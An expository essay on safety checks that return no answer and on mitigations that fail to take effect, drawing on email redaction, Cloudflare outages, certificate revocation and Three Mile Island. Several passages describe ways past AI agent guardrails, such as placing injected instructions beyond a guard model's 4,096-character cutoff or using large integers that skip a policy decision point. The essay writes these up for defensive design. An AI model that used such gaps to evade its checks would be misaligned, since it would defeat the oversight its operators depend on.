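# Safety checks that give no answer and required mitigations that fail to apply

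## The two failures and the steps between a check and an intervention

Many automated systems run a safety check before an action that could do harm. The check tries to establish whether harm is present, for example by using a classifier to read a request, a scanner to read a file or a sensor to measure the pressure in a tube. When the check finds something, the system applies a mitigation, an intervention such as deleting part of a text, refusing the request or stopping a pump. This can go wrong in two ways. The check may end without a usable answer, so that nobody knows whether there was any harm to prevent. Or the check may work and the system may decide to intervene, but the intervention may not take effect. Both failures appear in a log as errors, and it is easy to respond to them in the same way.

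Suppose an AI assistant has written an email to a customer and is about to send it. A scanner first searches the text for account numbers, and company rules require the software to redact any it finds before the email is sent. In one case, the scanner times out and returns nothing. In the other, the scanner finds an account number and the software calls the redaction step, which returns an error and leaves the digits in the text.

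When the scan times out, the company learns nothing about the email, and most such emails presumably contain no account number. If the redaction fails instead, the company already knows that the email contains an account number and has decided that the number must not go out, and it knows that the number is still there.

### From check to confirmation

Five steps lie between the draft and an email that the company can regard as dealt with: check, verdict, decision, enforcement and confirmation.

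The check takes in the email and passes on a raw result, such as a list of matching strings, a score or an error code. The verdict step turns that result into a statement about harm: an account number is present, absent or undetermined. Separating the two steps matters because an empty list of matches means a clean email only if the scanner read all of it. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of AI agents that work in a digital workspace, counts a run as unsafe if the records contain any of the warning signs it defines in advance. If they contain none, the run counts as safe only if the records are good enough to support that verdict. Otherwise, it counts as inconclusive.

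The decision step takes in the verdict and the operator's policy, and passes on an order: send, redact and then send, or hold. An order can have two parts. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, write the evaluation of a request q under policies Π as

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

where d is the decision and Γ is the set of obligations that come with it, such as a human approval or an entry in an audit log. In the email example d is "allow" and Γ contains the redaction. A program that reads d and drops Γ sends out the account number, and its log shows an email that the policy allowed.

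Obligations can also get less scrutiny than decisions. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, Shaw's own product for deciding whether an AI agent may use a tool. Oathpost runs two policy engines side by side and returns no decision if they differ on which rules a request breaks. It can also order a change to the request, such as removing an access key before the call goes out, but only one engine produces these changes and nothing compares them. Seven of the small faults that Shaw planted in the engines' code altered only these changes, and the cross-check missed all seven.

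In the enforcement step, a component called the enforcement point receives the order and acts on the email. Security engineers have long distinguished this component from the one that makes the decision. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the entry for *policy enforcement point* assigns decisions to a separate "policy decision point". The two often run on different machines, so an order can get lost on the way or reach a component that cannot carry it out.

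Confirmation uses evidence of what happened to the email, ideally the text that reached the mail server, to report that the order took effect, that it did not, or that this can't be determined. An early written form of this step appears in *The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol* (Durham, Boyle and colleagues, 2000), a networking standard under which devices such as routers, called enforcement points, ask a policy server for decisions and can report back that they have carried them out.

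A record of the decision cannot replace that report. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost's decision point in 70 runs with crashes, network cuts and other faults, for a total of 155,946 requests. Every decision that a client received had a record. But the log also held records for 287 requests that never got an answer, and for 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. Shaw writes that the log "lists decisions, not executions", so an auditor who assumes that everything recorded also ran will sometimes be wrong.

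The redaction step could have failed in a worse way than by returning an error. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, distinguishes clean failures from silent ones. In a clean failure, the action does not take effect, and the agent learns this and can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect but the result differs from the intended one. The distinction also applies to mitigations. A redaction step that overwrites the phone number instead of the account number, and then reports success, has failed silently, and only a person or program that checks the finished text will discover the mistake.

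### Open, closed and safe

A default is what the system does when a failure occurs and nobody intervenes. A system fails open if it lets the action go ahead after a failure, and fails closed if it stops the action. For example, email software that fails open sends the email, while software that fails closed leaves it in the drafts folder. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses "failing open" more broadly, to include any design in which an error causes a fallback to a less secure state than others available, such as using the weakest encryption.

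Neither term implies safety. A safe state is one in which the system does no harm, if such a state exists and the system can reach it. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, in which a broken wire made the signal show "stop". For the email, closed and safe are nearly the same, since an unsent email leaks nothing, although somebody may be waiting for it. They differ for a moving robot, because a gate that refused everything would also refuse the commands that bring the robot to rest. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate between a language model and the robot it controls. When its checker fails, the gate rejects ordinary actions but can still allow a short list of emergency actions, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position.

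A state can also be safe in only one respect. NIST's glossary describes *fail safe* as a way of ending operation that prevents damage to property and life, but adds that the failure "still might cause a security compromise". For example, a door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape a burning building but also makes it easier for thieves to enter.

Designers can choose from more than these two responses. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, which reproduces an item from NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists alerting the operators, doing nothing, restoring settings, shutting processes down and restarting the system. Under the COPS standard, a router that loses contact with its policy server should make its own decisions for a while, and it may keep using decisions it has already received.

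### Five states and one setting

At the end of the five steps, the email is in one of five states.

| State | What the evidence supports | The email |
|---|---|---|
| No harm found | The check finished, covered the whole input and found nothing | The scanner read the full text and matched no account number |
| Check inconclusive | Nothing, either way, about harm | The scanner timed out |
| Mitigation confirmed as applied | Harm was present and the intervention took effect | The text at the mail server has the digits overwritten |
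| Mitigation confirmed as failed | Harm is present and the intervention did not take effect | The redaction step returned an error and the digits are still there |
| Outcome unconfirmed | Harm was present; nobody knows whether the intervention took effect | The connection to the redaction service dropped after the order went out, and the email may have left |

"No harm found" is weaker than "no harm", since a scanner can read everything and still miss a number in an unusual format. The table also leaves out the case in which the check finds harm and the policy orders nothing, which is a choice and not a failure. Oathpost has a mode that records the calls it would have refused but lets them run, so that operators can try out a policy before they enforce it.

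*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines fail-closed and fail-open for cases where the enforcement machinery itself breaks down. It also requires a third state, "unevaluated", for actions on which the system reached no verdict. Counting these actions as compliant would make an agent look more reliable than it is, and counting them as violations would make it look less reliable, so the paper excludes them from the total. Mitigations need a state between "applied" and "not applied" for the same reason. If an operator records every unconfirmed redaction as "applied", the redaction step's success rate will look better than the evidence supports.

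A single "fail open or closed" setting cannot serve all of these states, most obviously because it does not apply to all of them. In Oathpost, the setting takes effect when no usable decision is available, for example because the client cannot reach the decision point. After the failed redaction, a decision is available, so the setting does not apply. What happens to the email depends on how the code handles an error in the redaction step, if it handles one at all. A stricter setting does not change this. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a model checks each of an agent's proposed tool calls, and invalid replies, errors and timeouts all fail closed. That rule covers failures of the checker, but not a block that the checker orders and that fails to stop the call.

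A designer could widen the setting so that it applies to every error. If it were set to open, the system would send the email after the timed-out scan, but it would also send the account number after the failed redaction. A fault in a text-editing routine would then overturn a decision the system had already made. If it were set to closed, the system would hold both emails, and every scanner outage would stop all outgoing mail. There may be good reasons for either policy, but a single setting can't treat the two emails differently.

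The setting fits the unconfirmed outcome worst. If the email has already gone, failing closed can't stop it, so the useful response is to find out whether it went, for example by looking in the sent folder. Sending the order again can also do harm if the customer then gets two emails. Oathpost's client does not repeat a request that timed out after it was sent, because the decision point may already have recorded an answer. If the failed mitigation was itself a block, failing closed would mean ordering the same block again, so the system needs a different enforcement point or some other way to reach a safe state.

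### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The advice to fail closed comes from an older principle in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among its eight design principles and credits the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access unless there is a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that when such a system has a fault, it tends to refuse people who should get in, which is safe and soon noticed because they complain. If a system instead grants access unless there is a reason to refuse, a fault tends to let in people who should be kept out, and this may go unnoticed.

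The account-number scanner is a mechanism of exclusion, since the email goes out unless the scanner finds a reason to stop it. By Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning, the company should instead send nothing until a completed scan has cleared it, so it should hold the email when the scan times out. How strongly this reasoning supports holding the email depends on the premise that refusal is safe. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the premise held because the 1975 paper was about the use of information, and that it can fail where software controls physical things. One of his examples is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. By his account, the pilots tried to override the stall-control software and did not get control.

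The principle is much less useful for the failed redaction. It concerns how a system decides between yes and no, and it assumes that a no will hold. A later textbook chapter, *Design Principles*, adds that a program which cannot complete its task should undo its changes to the security state of the system before it terminates. In the chapter's example, a mail server that cannot write a message to the proper directory should close the connection, report the error and stop, without trying to store the message somewhere else. For the redaction, this means holding the email and not looking for another way to send it. But the advice still assumes that the program can stop.

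The two failures may deserve different defaults. The email could be sent after a timed-out scan but held after a failed redaction, because only in the second case does anyone know of a harm. However, the lenient default is open to abuse if the content being checked can make the check fail. Shaw found such a case when testing Oathpost. At one of the four places where Oathpost can intercept a tool call, an integer of 2^53 or more in the call's arguments meant that the software never consulted the decision point. In sessions set to fail open, Oathpost did not stop the call, and the only trace was a counter of missing evidence. The agent chooses that integer, so anyone who can steer the agent can choose it indirectly. A case for the lenient default therefore cannot rest on how often scanners time out by accident.

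## When a check returns no answer

A scanner can leave the company without an answer about an email for reasons other than a timeout. The scanning service may be down. The scanner may be unable to scan an attachment because it is password-protected or exceeds the size limit. The scanner may read only the first pages of a long attachment, or send back a reply that the email software cannot parse. A bug or a setting may make the software skip the scan without anybody noticing, as happened with a safety check in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s.

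In all of these cases, the scanner has measured only part of what the company wanted to know, or none of it. A score close to the threshold is different because the scan is complete but the result is inconclusive. Suppose the scanner reads the whole email, finds a string of digits that could be an account number or a parcel number, and scores it 0.49, while company rules require redaction from 0.5 upwards. Software with a single threshold will still file this email under "no harm found".

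Rerunning the scan makes sense after an outage, but rescanning an email that scored 0.49 will usually produce the same score, so the company needs other evidence, such as a person's review of the email. If outages happen at random, an unscanned email is about as likely to contain an account number as any other email, while one that scored 0.49 is probably much more likely to contain one.

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes how the company, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, scores web requests from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). For scores from 2 to 29, which mean "likely automated", Cloudflare suggests a challenge, an extra test that lets real people through. A score of 0 means that the software did not evaluate the request, for example because another feature redirected it first. Cloudflare warns that a 0 does not indicate that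 a request is safe or human.

Partial scans are especially hard to notice because the scanner returns an ordinary verdict. Until December 2025, Cloudflare's web firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of a request's body in memory for analysis, so anything beyond that point presumably went unread. Cloudflare began raising the limit to 1 megabyte after the disclosure of a serious flaw in React, a popular web framework, because many at-risk applications accept requests of that size (Cloudflare, 2025). Some products report incomplete scans. Microsoft's data-loss prevention software lets administrators write separate rules for files it could not scan completely.

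### A third verdict

Researchers in runtime verification have worked out a precise way to represent a check that has not decided. In this field, a program called a monitor watches another program run and compares its behaviour with a formal rule. The monitor has seen only the beginning of the run, and the rule may depend on what happens later. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. If u is the sequence of events so far and φ is the rule, the verdict is

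- true, if every possible continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no possible continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

Their example comes from the programming language C++. A C++ program sets up some objects before its main part starts, in an order that the language does not fix. If the program starts a parallel thread too early, the thread may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The rule is therefore that no thread may start until initialisation has finished, which they write as ¬spawn U init ("no spawn until init").

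| Events so far | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| settings | Inconclusive | Either spawn or init may come first |
| settings, log file | Inconclusive | As before |
| settings, log file, init | True | No later event can break the rule |
| settings, log file, spawn | False | No later event can repair the violation |

A monitor that can only report "true" or "false" would have to choose one after the log file opens. If it reported "true" because nothing had gone wrong yet, an operator could take this as clearance, even though the next event might be a spawn. Bauer and colleagues reject two-valued monitors for this reason.

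Waiting does not always produce an answer. If a rule requires a server to keep responding again and again forever, no finite observation can settle whether the server obeys it, because the server could still go on to keep or break the rule. Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a run "ugly" if no further events can lead to a verdict of true or false. An earlier design merged this state with "satisfied", since the monitor can't report a violation from either. Bauer and colleagues objected to grouping a program that has met the rule with one that nobody will ever be able to show has met or broken it. Password-protected attachments pose a similar problem in practice, because a scanner that can't open the file gets no result however often it retries.

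In this scheme, a monitor that returns an inconclusive verdict has always seen every event so far. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), which builds on the scheme, describes the undecided formulae as those that need further states. A monitor that cannot see part of the system may be unable to judge a rule whatever happens next. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds an "undefined" outcome for this case. Its monitor has six outcomes, including "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view".

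Few working systems need six, but some do have a third. *zeph-sanitizer 0.20.2* on docs.rs is a software library for an AI agent called Zeph. Its optional guardrail sends incoming text to a second language model, which looks for prompt injection, that is, instructions meant to manipulate the agent. The guard model has to reply "SAFE", or "UNSAFE" with a reason. The code turns this into one of three verdicts:

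- Safe;
- Flagged;
- Error, if the call fails or takes longer than a time limit, which is half a second by default.

A reply in any other form counts as Flagged, because an attacker may have manipulated the guard model too. A comment in the same file still lists unparseable replies under Error, which suggests that the classification was not obvious.

A third verdict helps only if the rest of the program uses it. The library's should_block() function reports whether to reject the text, and it returns "false" for an Error. The calling program has to use a second function to find out whether the operator wants errors to fail open or closed. The default is closed, but a program that calls only should_block() will let through every text whose check timed out, whatever the setting.

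An operator trying out the guardrail may configure it to warn about flagged text without blocking it. If the operator leaves the error setting at its default, the library will recommend blocking text it could not check, while letting through, with a warning, text that the guard model has identified as an attack.

The library also has no verdict for text that it has only partly checked. By default, it passes only the first 4,096 characters to the guard model. If the model returns "SAFE", the library marks the whole text Safe and records the truncation only in the debugging log. An attacker can therefore evade the check by placing instructions after the cutoff, for example at character 5,000.

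### When an error counts as a pass

GitHub, a service on which programmers store and review code, lets a project require certain checks, such as automated tests, before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Status checks* lists separate conclusions for checks that failed, timed out, were skipped or ended neutrally. But GitHub reports the status of a skipped job as "Success", and the job does not prevent the merge even if the project requires it.

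A skipped check can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a required job runs only after a test job succeeds. If the test job fails, GitHub skips the required job, and GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* warns that the skipped job may not block the merge. If a filter instead causes GitHub to skip a whole workflow (a file of jobs that belong together), the checks stay "Pending" and the merge has to wait. Whether a skipped check counts as a pass therefore depends on whether GitHub skipped a single job or the whole workflow.

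CircleCI, a company that runs such tests for other firms, planned in 2025 to report skipped jobs as successes to match GitHub's definition. CircleCI's *Paused* announced a postponement after user feedback. The company later dropped the plan for one of its connections to GitHub and decided not to report skipped jobs at all. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company decided this because required checks must run and pass before a merge.

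Storing a skipped check as a success also erases the record that it was skipped. If maintainers discover a fault in a test system a month later, they will want to know which changes went in untested so that they can test them now, but the records will show those changes as having passed.

A missing answer can also look like an ordinary number. A Cloudflare score of 0 means "not computed", but a rule that compares scores treats it as a number below 1. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* offers website owners several sample rules. One blocks requests with a score below 30 unless they come from a known good bot, so it also blocks an ordinary visitor whose score is 0. Another pair of rules blocks a score of exactly 1 and challenges scores above 1 and below 30, so a request with a score of 0 passes both. An owner who uses one of these examples also chooses how missing scores are handled, probably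 without realising it.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's bot-detection module stopped producing valid scores across much of the company's network. The failure began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC, according to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025). The module depends on a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, that its machine-learning model uses. After the change, the query that builds this file returned duplicate rows, and the file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features. The model normally used about 60.

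Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one called FL2. The code in FL2 did not handle the error and crashed, so the proxy returned server errors for all traffic that depended on the module. The old version, FL, returned no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of 0. Customers with rules to block bots saw many false positives, presumably because their rules treated 0 as a very low score. Customers on FL whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

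Visitors to affected websites saw a page reporting an error in Cloudflare's network. The outage also stopped most users from logging in through Access, Cloudflare's login service, although existing sessions continued. No one whose login failed reached the application behind it. Cloudflare's email security service, by contrast, kept delivering mail after it lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations, but it detected spam less accurately for a while. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems worked normally by 17:06.

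Neither proxy had a separate state for requests that bot detection could not score. When the score was missing, the new version refused to serve the page, while the old one supplied a number that customers' rules then used as a real score. The refusals harmed more visitors, but the false number was probably harder to diagnose because the old proxy reported no error.

A second outage, on 5 December 2025, also involved a missing result. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Engineers had switched off a rule whose only purpose was to run a set of test rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but then tried to read their nonexistent results and returned errors to visitors. In its account of the outage, Cloudflare promised that if a configuration file was corrupt, its software would return to a known good state or "pass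 traffic without scoring". It also said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two places where better handling could have contained the November failure. The code that read the faulty file should have fallen back on validated defaults, and when the module failed, the proxy should have let traffic through with "a passable classification". But if the proxy fills in a plausible score, customers' rules will again treat an invented number as a measurement, so the proxy would also need to mark the score as missing.

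In the spring of 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Where possible, its software now falls back to the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". Where it can't, each team has chosen whether it fails open or closed, based on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot-detection module tries the old file first and fails open if that doesn't work.

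Letting visitors through without a bot score seems right for most websites. The score is one of several inputs to a customer's rules, and an unscored visitor does less damage than an outage. The choice is harder for a login page that relies on bot scores to stop automated password guessing, and the promised option to fail closed would matter there.

### Checks that an attacker can stop

Nobody outside Cloudflare caused the missing scores in November, although its engineers first suspected an attack. The errors came and went because the system produced a new file every few minutes and only some were faulty. If an outsider had been able to stop the scoring, a module that failed open would have let that person's requests through.

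Sending unscanned emails carries the same risk that appeared with tool calls when large integers bypassed Oathpost's decision point. Only people who want to get something past a check have a reason to make it fail, so harmful cases may be much more common among unanswered checks than in general. Where accidental timeouts are rare, even a few deliberate ones can greatly increase the proportion of harmful cases.

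Check Point, a security company, describes a web firewall that waits up to three seconds for a verdict on a request and then lets the request through. After several such failures in a row, the firewall enters a "transparency mode" that protects the connection to the website. This design keeps a site running when the scanner is overloaded, but it would also help an attacker who could write requests that take more than three seconds to analyse.

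The best-documented dispute over this problem concerns web browsers. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. If a thief steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate. For many years, browsers asked the authority about each certificate they encountered, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The standard allows three replies, which *cert_status.rs* on docs.rs lists as good, revoked and unknown. Even "unknown" is an answer from the authority, so it differs from receiving no reply.

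Browsers generally treated the absence of a reply as a pass, a policy known as soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, gave two reasons for this in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) on his blog ImperialViolet. Hotel and airport wireless networks often make people sign in on a secure web page and block all other traffic until they do, including the query to the authority, so a browser that required a reply would never load the sign-in page. If an authority's servers broke down, such a browser would also be unable to reach any site that relied on its certificates.

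Langley nevertheless considered the checks nearly useless. Revocation matters most when an attacker has stolen a site's key and is intercepting the victim's connection to impersonate the site. That attacker can usually block the query too, and the browser then accepts the stolen certificate. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks could work against an attacker close to the website's server, who cannot interfere with the victim's other traffic, but Langley argued that such an attacker could obtain new certificates from other authorities. The checks also had drawbacks for every user. A successful query took about 0.3 seconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it told the authority which site the user was visiting.

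The security company GRC did not accept that browsers had to choose between soft-fail and giving up the queries. It recommended a Firefox setting that rejects a certificate if no reply arrives. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reports that the company's staff had always used the setting and "never encountered a single problem". Their experience shows that the strict policy can work for people who choose it and know how to turn it off. It is weak evidence about travellers trying to get past a hotel's sign-in page, who would see only that the browser had stopped working.

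As a compromise, a website can fetch a recent OCSP reply itself and send it with its certificate, so that the browser need not contact the authority. An extension called Must-Staple let the certificate declare that the site would always do this. Mozilla's *CA/History of Revocation Checking* records that Firefox would then fail closed for that site if the reply was missing. An attacker with a stolen certificate of this kind gained nothing from blocking the query. But few websites used Must-Staple, and Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, set 7 May 2025 as the date it would start refusing requests for such certificates.

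A list mostly replaced the live queries. In 2012 Langley announced that Chrome would stop making them and would receive a regular list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can defeat a live query just by blocking it during the attack, but keeping a listed revocation from reaching the victim is much harder, because the attacker has to block the victim's updates continuously from the moment of revocation.

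Such a list may cover only some revocations. Langley argued that most revocations happen for administrative reasons and that Chrome could leave them out. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that Chrome's list contained about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Mozilla considers this selection unsafe, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason and the stated reasons are often ambiguous. Since version 137, Firefox on desktop computers has kept a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates the list every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day, and looks up each certificate on the user's own machine. Mozilla planned to switch off live queries in version 142 for the most common type of certificate.

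Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak, the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason, followed by the cost of running the service, so the closure does not show that Let's Encrypt had accepted Langley's argument about attackers.

A local list can still be out of date, but a browser that has one always gets an answer, and an attacker on the network can't block that answer during an attack. Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the remaining risk, because a thief has less time to benefit from a missed revocation. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates generally available that expire after 160 hours, just over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents them as a way to rely less on revocation, which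 it calls "an unreliable system". Website owners have to ask for these certificates, and most still use ones that last 90 days. Industry rules will limit all certificates to 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

### When the scan is itself required

A compliance officer might object to treating a missed scan as only a gap in knowledge. If the company has a rule that its software must scan every email before release, the scan is a required step that the company knows did not happen. In the notation of Raghav and colleagues, the scan is one of the obligations in Γ, like the redaction. On this view, the timed-out scan and the failed redaction are the same kind of failure and should have the same default.

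Whether this is right depends on the kind of duty the rule creates. One way to tell is to imagine that the scanner is down and a manager reads the whole email and finds no account number. If the company would then be willing to send the email, the scan was a way to check for account numbers, and other evidence can replace it. If the rule still forbids sending the email, the duty to scan is unconditional. A company might want an unconditional duty because a contract requires proof that every message was scanned, or because it expects attackers to exploit any exception.

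If the duty is unconditional, the objection is correct about the default, and the company should hold the email after the timeout, just as it would after the failed redaction. Most emails are harmless, but whoever wrote the rule could have taken that into account, and an employee who sends the email anyway is reopening a decision that belongs to someone else. Must-Staple let website owners impose this kind of duty on browsers. An ordinary OCSP query only informed the browser's decision, and browser makers could reasonably ask whether the information was worth the delay and the loss of privacy.

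The two failures still differ in what the company knows and what it should do next. If an unscanned email goes out, the company has broken its rule but may not have leaked anything. It can scan the sent copy the next morning and will probably find nothing. If an email goes out after a failed redaction, the company has sent a customer's account number to someone who shouldn't have it, and may have to tell the customer. If the email is still in the drafts folder, a completed scan that finds nothing resolves a missed scan, but after a failed redaction another scan would only find the same digits again. So although the objection removes the distinction from the decision about release, the distinction matters just as much for repair and reporting.

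An unconditional duty also needs a definition of when the software has fulfilled it. GitHub lets projects mark a check as "required" but counts a skipped job as a success, so a required check can pass without running. GitHub advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped. The company would likewise have to decide whether an email counts as scanned if the scanner read only the first 4,096 characters. The rule also doesn't resolve the case of the email that scored 0.49. The scanner read the whole email, so the company has fulfilled its duty, but it still doesn't know whether the digits are an account number.

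## When a decided intervention does not take effect

After the scanner finds an account number and the company's software orders a redaction, the redaction can still fail in at least five ways.

| What goes wrong | The email | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | The program reads "allow" and drops the order to redact | An order in the decision log with no matching entry from the redaction step |
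| Attempted with an error | The redaction step cannot edit the text and returns an error | The error message, if the calling program reads it |
| Reported as done but ineffective | The digits are still readable, but the redaction step reports success | An independent reading of the finished text |
| Applied too late | The redaction finishes two seconds after the email has left | The times of both events, from clocks that agree |
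| Applied to one copy only | The body is clean, but an attached PDF still contains the number | A search of everything that went out |

An order that no component attempts is hard to notice because no component reports a failure. Oathpost's log of decisions could not reveal this by itself, so somebody has to compare the list of orders with the list of completed redactions.

An error message is easier to notice, but it may not show how much of the work was done. A redaction step that has to remove four account numbers might overwrite three and crash on the fourth, and the only way to find out which numbers remain is to check the text.

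False reports of success are more dangerous, partly because the report usually comes from the component that made the mistake. If a redaction tool draws a black box over the digits but leaves the characters in the file, it will report success, and a person looking at the page will see nothing wrong. Rerunning the original scanner on the finished file is an easy way to catch this, although it will probably miss any number it missed the first time.

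Engineers who design industrial safety systems have a term for the time available before an intervention comes too late. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (1999), defines "process safety time" in a draft of IEC 61508, its standard for electronic safety systems. It is the period between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the event itself, if the safety system does nothing. Where a system has no spare parts to fall back on and has to act often or continuously, the standard requires that

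time between tests + time to reach a safe state < process safety time

Suppose a tank overflows 60 seconds after its filling control fails. If the system tests the control every 40 seconds and a backup valve takes 15 seconds to close, the valve closes at least five seconds before the tank would overflow. If the tests run every 50 seconds, the tank may overflow before the valve closes, even though the test and the valve both work as designed. A filter that deletes a chatbot's answer after the user has read it also acts too late.

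When a second, unredacted copy goes out, the confirmation may still be accurate. The redaction step changed the text it received, but it never received the attachment or the older message quoted at the bottom of the email. To find such gaps, the company could send a made-up account number through its own system and then search every outgoing copy for it.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

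The best-known case of mistaking an order for its effect happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump had stopped. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, and the control system cut the power that had opened it. But the valve stuck open. A lamp on the control panel indicated that the power was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours.

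The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the indicator lamp for the valve that stuck open "showed only that the signal had been sent" to close it. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The people who added it therefore knew that the valve could stick, but they still connected the lamp to the closing signal.

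In the terms used for the email, the operators had an unconfirmed outcome, but the panel showed it as confirmed. They also had evidence from the temperature in the pipe behind the valve. One emergency procedure listed 200°F there as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. However, a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe was usually hot. The shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of about 200°F and attributed the new ones to heat left over from the valve's normal opening.

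The lamp was only one cause of the accident. The operators saw the water level rise in the tank that regulates the system's pressure, feared that the system was overfilling, and cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the open valve, if the operators had not cut the flow. It also criticised their training and the plant's procedures.

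A second valve, the block valve, could have stopped the leak at any time. The operators closed it at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, but by then the top of the core was above the water. At Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, a relief valve also stuck open in September 1977. Operators there shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences, although the reactor was running at only 9% power.

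The usual lesson is to measure the effect rather than the order, but a designer can measure the effect at several points. At Three Mile Island, a sensor could have measured the position of the relief valve, the flow through the pipe behind it or the amount of water left around the core. The amount of water matters most for safety, but it changes slowly and for many reasons. Measuring the valve's position is quick and specific, but a valve that looks closed can still leak. It therefore makes sense to measure at more than one point. For the email, the company could check both the draft after the redaction and the text that reaches the mail server.

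Somebody also has to notice the measurement. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the pumps' water lines, so no water could get through. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. The lights showed the right information, but people had to compare it with the running pumps. A computer could have made that comparison and raised an alarm, although another alarm might not have helped much, because more than 100 went off early in the accident and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

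### When no acknowledgement arrives

Suppose the redaction runs on another company's server. The email software sends the order, waits ten seconds and receives nothing. The order may have got lost, the server may have received it but crashed before changing the text, or the server may have redacted the text and sent a reply that got lost. The email software receives no reply in any of these cases, so it cannot determine whether the text was redacted. Waiting longer helps if the reply is only slow, but no fixed waiting time rules out an even slower reply.

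Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment, the two generals problem. Two generals want to attack a city from opposite sides and will lose unless they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but does not know whether it arrived, and so on.

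No number of confirmations solves this. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest exchange that does. The enemy might capture the last messenger, so the plan has to work even if the last message never arrives. But then the generals could leave that message out and still be sure of a joint attack, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

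The email software has an easier task than the generals because it only has to determine whether the redaction happened, and a single reply from the server would be enough. But that reply isn't guaranteed to arrive. An acknowledgement from the email software could confirm to the server that its reply was received, but the reply might still never reach the email software.

If the server doesn't reply, the obvious response is to send the order again. This is safe if carrying out the order twice has the same effect as carrying it out once, which programmers call idempotence. "Replace every account number with Xs" is idempotent, but repeating "Delete the second line" would delete a line that should have stayed. The sender can often make a non-idempotent order safe to repeat by attaching a unique number, so that the server can detect the repeat and return the earlier result. The server must then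 keep its record of completed orders even if it crashes.

Even an idempotent order can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose an operator orders a valve to close, gets no reply, repeats the order and later opens the valve. If the repeated order was delayed in the network, it may arrive after that and close the valve again. If orders are numbered in sequence, the valve's controller can ignore any order older than the last one it carried out.

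Checking the current state is usually safer than repeating a command. The email software can repeatedly fetch the text and look for the digits without changing anything. But even if the draft no longer contains the digits or a retry succeeds, the original email may have been sent in the meantime.

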